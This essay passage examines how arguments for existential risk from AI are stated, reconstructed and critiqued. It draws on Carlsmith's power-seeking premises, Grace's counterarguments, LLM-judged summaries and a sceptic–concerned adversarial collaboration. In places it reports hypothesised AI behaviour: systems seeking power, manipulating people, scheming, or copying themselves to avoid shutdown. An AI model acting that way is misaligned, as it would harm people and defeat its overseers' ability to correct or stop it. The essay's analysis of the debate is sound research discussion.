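| Such systems will be possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 10% | 90% | 75% |
| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Safe ones will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 80% | 0.1% |
| Some will seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 10% | 30% |
| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 75% | 90% | 0.5% |
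| That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | not given | 70% | 98% |
| Overall | about 5% | 2% | 2% | 0.00002% |

Wallace and the engineer both estimated 2 percent, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone would be able to build such systems by 2070. The engineer expected that they could, but thought people would probably prevent a trillion dollars of damage. If both became certain of the first premise and changed nothing else, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17 percent and the engineer's only to 2.5 percent. Their overall estimates alone would not have shown this difference, and a critic trying to reassure them both would have needed a different argument for each.

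Thorstad disagreed most with Carlsmith on the third premise, where his figure is 400 times lower. He had asked for a better positive argument that AI systems would seek power, and he later examined the leading arguments for that claim in his 2026 paper.

But splitting an argument into premises can distort the estimate. If a cautious person never gives any premise more than 90 percent, the total can't exceed 53 percent with six premises, or 73 percent with three. Carlsmith acknowledged this problem and added a three-premise version in an appendix, which also came to about 5 percent, though he warned that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to happen. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave the three premises 85, 95 and 95 percent, which gives a total of 77 percent. So the number of premises explains little of the gap between Carlsmith's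 estimate and Soares's.

*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* raises a related objection. Eli Lifland thought Carlsmith's report focused on avoiding a catastrophe, when it could have asked how people would reach a state in which catastrophe was extremely unlikely. Reaching such a state also requires many things to go right. He suspected that the report's framing led everyone, including reviewers, to underestimate the risk.

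People can interpret an argument's premises differently even when the premises are numbered. Soares wrote that he would use his own concept of "AI systems worth worrying about" instead of Carlsmith's definition, and that this might explain some of their apparent disagreement. For example, Soares counted a system as planning even if it only produced designs for tiny machines that people then built. He also restricted his concept to alien minds that don't extend a human's will. Carlsmith replied that he wouldn't include this restriction in the definition, because he wanted to leave open whether such systems would do what people intended.

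Later writers may change the premises too. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) handles this well. It matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises in a table and warns that they are not identical. It claims, for instance, that some capable systems with the wrong goals will seek power to achieve them. Carlsmith's fourth premise also requires a trillion dollars of damage, so evidence could support the review's claim and leave his premise in doubt.

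Carlsmith also wrote that his own estimate moved between about 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. Refuting one of his premises would lower the estimated risk but not eliminate it, because catastrophe could happen in ways the premises don't cover. It would still be worthwhile for a critic to try, since Carlsmith said he would be "a *lot* less worried" for at least the next half-century if one or more of the premises turned out to be false.

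### A critic's reconstruction

If defenders haven't written down their premises, a critic can. Katja Grace did this in 2022 in the AI Impacts list of counterarguments, before raising any objections. She outlined the case in three parts: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably lead to a future about as bad as an empty universe, and enough such systems will probably make the future very bad. She listed reasons for each part and grouped her objections by the part they addressed.

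In one objection, Grace answered Yudkowsky's older thesis that leaving out a single human value, such as our dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. She said that a face looks wrong without a nose, but AI systems that learn to draw faces from examples almost never leave one out. Readers could see from her outline that this objection was about whether an AI's goals would be bad, not whether it would have goals.

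A group of defenders soon replied that Grace's outline was roughly the case they would make too, so her target was not a hollow man, although she had assembled it from conversations and reading instead of taking it from one author. The defenders also listed changes they would make. Grace had discussed whether AI systems would maximise a utility function. They dropped that idea and called a system goal-directed if it "ensures fairly reliably that some objective will be achieved", whatever happens inside it.

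This change answered some objections but left the defenders with more to explain. Grace had imagined a system made of many simple rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north", that tidies a house and doesn't try to control anything else. Under the new definition, that system is goal-directed but harmless, so the defenders had to explain why other goal-directed systems would be dangerous. They argued that a system able to do what all of humanity currently can't, such as preventing every disease, must find new methods, and that most of these would involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. They admitted that part of their case rested on "fuzzy intuitions".

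They also accepted that a small error in an AI's values would be harmless if it was equally small in every situation. They worried instead about values that are nearly right in simple situations and badly wrong elsewhere. This answers the comparison with faces better than saying that Grace had misunderstood the argument, because it makes clear what she would have to show next.

A critic's reconstruction may still omit the premise that matters most to defenders, as Grace acknowledged. Defenders can also leave a stronger version of a critic's argument unanswered. One commenter told the defenders that Grace's list supported a more interesting claim than the one they had answered, which was that things would go well if AI progress was slow. The commenter agreed that her post was not about this claim. It was a steelman of her argument, so the defenders were not unfair to leave it unanswered.

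Reconstructions should also include any limits on the original claim. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc comments on a paper about whether humanity will survive AI and restates the argument at issue as two premises: AI systems will keep improving until they are extremely powerful, and if they become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity. Svarc adds that the paper is about the next few thousand years. Without that note, a critic might take a reason to expect slow progress this century as a refutation of the first premise.

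### Dates, names and language models as readers

Dating each version takes little effort and prevents some disputes. Carlsmith added a note in May 2022 saying that his estimate had risen from about 5 percent to more than 10 percent, and left the original figures in place. But his note gave only the new total, so readers couldn't tell which premises he had become more confident about. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) goes further by linking to an archived copy of each web page it cites. If Barnett and Bensinger had done this in 2023, later readers could have seen exactly what Barnett's post said when Bensinger answered it.

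Knowing the date of a text identifies its wording but doesn't settle what it means. People still disagree about what Hubinger was counting in his talk, even though they know when he gave it. Naming versions can also give defenders an excuse. Someone with six named versions of an argument can always say that a critic refuted one he doesn't hold, so he should say which one he now holds.

People have also begun to ask language models whether a summary is fair. In 2025, Shlegeris showed models MacAskill's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and Bensinger's summary of the review. The models rated the summary inaccurate and unfair based on the review alone. Shlegeris knew MacAskill and had talked to him about these questions, so he might have been reading things into the review. Claude's assessment was much the same as his, which he took as evidence that he wasn't. He suggested that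 Bensinger check future summaries this way.

Hoping to keep his own bias out, MacAskill gave GPT-5 Pro a copy of the book and had it describe what the book argues and what readers would think it argues. In the first description, the authors urge a global halt to AI development and, if necessary, "neutralizing rogue datacenters". In the second, the book is a manifesto calling for governments to be ready to "sabotage or bomb" datacenters.

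The first question is reasonable to ask a model, because anyone can check the answer against the book. The second requires the model to predict how people will react, and nobody surveyed readers to check the prediction. The wording of a question can also sway a model's answer, so someone who hopes to be told that an opponent was unfair may well get that answer. It would help to publish the question, remove the names, have the model quote the passage that a summary gets wrong, and submit one's own summary of the opponent to the same test.

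Even a perfect reader could only compare a summary with a text. If MacAskill had played down his worries in the review, as Bensinger thought, a model given only the review couldn't detect that. It also couldn't determine whether the text it was given contains the version a critic ought to answer.

### Do sceptics disagree because they don't know the best version?

Defenders who complain that critics have attacked a weak version of an argument often imply that the critics would be more worried if they knew the strong one. The reviews of Carlsmith's report are evidence against this as a general explanation of the disagreement. All twelve reviewers read the same long and careful text, yet their estimates of the risk ranged from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent.

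In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tested the idea more directly through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with strong records of predicting world events. The other eleven were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended or approved the experts in this second group.

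For eight weeks, the two groups debated online and met in pairs for video calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read a series of essays making the case for concern and questioned specialists in AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31.

Almost nobody changed sides. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The project defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a near-total and permanent collapse. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

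At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Both groups listed the difficulty of killing everyone and the lack of real examples behind the theory for the sceptics, and rapid progress and the difficulty of alignment for those concerned. The researchers reported "moderate evidence" against the idea that the groups disagreed because they hadn't engaged with or understood each other.

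The summaries didn't match perfectly. The sceptics also argued that there isn't enough evidence that AI systems would want to harm large numbers of people, but the concerned group's summary of the sceptics' case had nothing similar among its main points. The sceptics were much more likely than the concerned group to name caution about an unlikely disaster as one of the best arguments for concern, perhaps because they found that argument the most persuasive themselves. The researchers acknowledged that deeper understanding might take longer.

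The researchers recruited sceptics who had taken part in a forecasting tournament on existential risks the year before and had given AI less than a 1 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100. This excluded anyone the tournament had persuaded to worry. The result therefore shows that more argument didn't change committed sceptics' minds, but it is weaker evidence about people who have never heard the arguments.

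Severin Field surveyed AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Those who knew least about these ideas were also the least concerned. Field concluded that this gap in knowledge appears to influence how experts judge existential risk.

The survey suggests explaining the arguments would make experts more worried, while the adversarial collaboration suggests it would hardly matter. But the survey found only a correlation. Worried people have more reason to read about AI safety, and someone who heard a bad argument for it early on may never have read further. Someone can also know the field's vocabulary without knowing its best argument.

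Both results could be right if the arguments have most of their effect the first time someone hears them. A newer study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), fits that explanation. It surveyed the audience of a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. The median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI, if nobody impeded its development, rose from 50 percent before the event to 70 percent after. People who already knew more about the subject tended to change their estimates less.

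That audience started out 500 times more worried than the median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration, although the two groups answered different questions. People who go to a talk on AI risk may also be unusually open to it. Most importantly, a change of mind doesn't show that the speakers presented a good argument, since a weak version told well can also persuade. To test whether the strongest version matters, researchers would have to give some newcomers a careful version and others a popular one, then compare the groups some months later.

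The adversarial collaboration also found that the sceptics mostly distrusted long theoretical arguments of any kind, so a more careful version of one is unlikely to persuade them. They said they would change their estimates if AI systems demonstrated dangerous abilities. One of the questions that best separated the groups was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But the researchers calculated that learning the answer would on average close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

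Critics sometimes miss the best version of an argument, as Belrose and Pope did when they left out two of Carlsmith's arguments. But a defender can't assume that this is why critics disagree, and has to show what they missed and why it would change the conclusion.

### Who has to write the better version down

Suppose Ruth refutes an argument and Daniel answers, "That is not my argument." If he only wants to correct the record, he can point to the paragraph she overlooked. He doesn't have to write anything new, and she should correct her reply.

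If Daniel says that a better version already exists, he has to say where it is, by giving the title of a particular post and ideally the passage. Telling readers to "read the literature" is not enough, and neither was Collier's advice to read Yudkowsky's old blog posts, which run to more than a million words.

It is harder to decide which version counts when nobody has written the better one down. Daniel can then truthfully say that Ruth hasn't refuted him, but he can't expect anyone else to become more confident because of an argument they haven't seen. Whether he has to write it down depends on what he is asking of other people. Hubinger didn't have to write a paper just because he was misread, but if he had been asking a government to pass a law because of the counting argument, he would have had a duty to publish a version the public could check before the law passed.

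The text can be short, as long as its author states the premises and a level of confidence in the conclusion. Bensinger's five premises fit on a page, and Greenblatt wrote a new argument for scheming in a forum comment.

If Ruth answers the written version and hears again that it isn't the real argument, she can reasonably ask Daniel what would change his mind, and by how much. The participants in the adversarial collaboration answered such questions with numbers. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned person who puts the risk at 25 percent and names an event with a 20 percent chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, the person's estimate falls to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7 percent. Daniel could write down something similar even if he found it hard to put his whole argument into words. If he can't name any finding or refuted premise that would change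 his mind, Ruth has no reason to keep answering new versions.

Critics take on the same duty when they make broad claims. If Ruth writes that there is no good argument for worrying about AI, she has to say where she looked and answer the best version she found. If a defender refutes one of her objections and she replies that it wasn't her real reason for doubt, the defender may also ask for the better objection.
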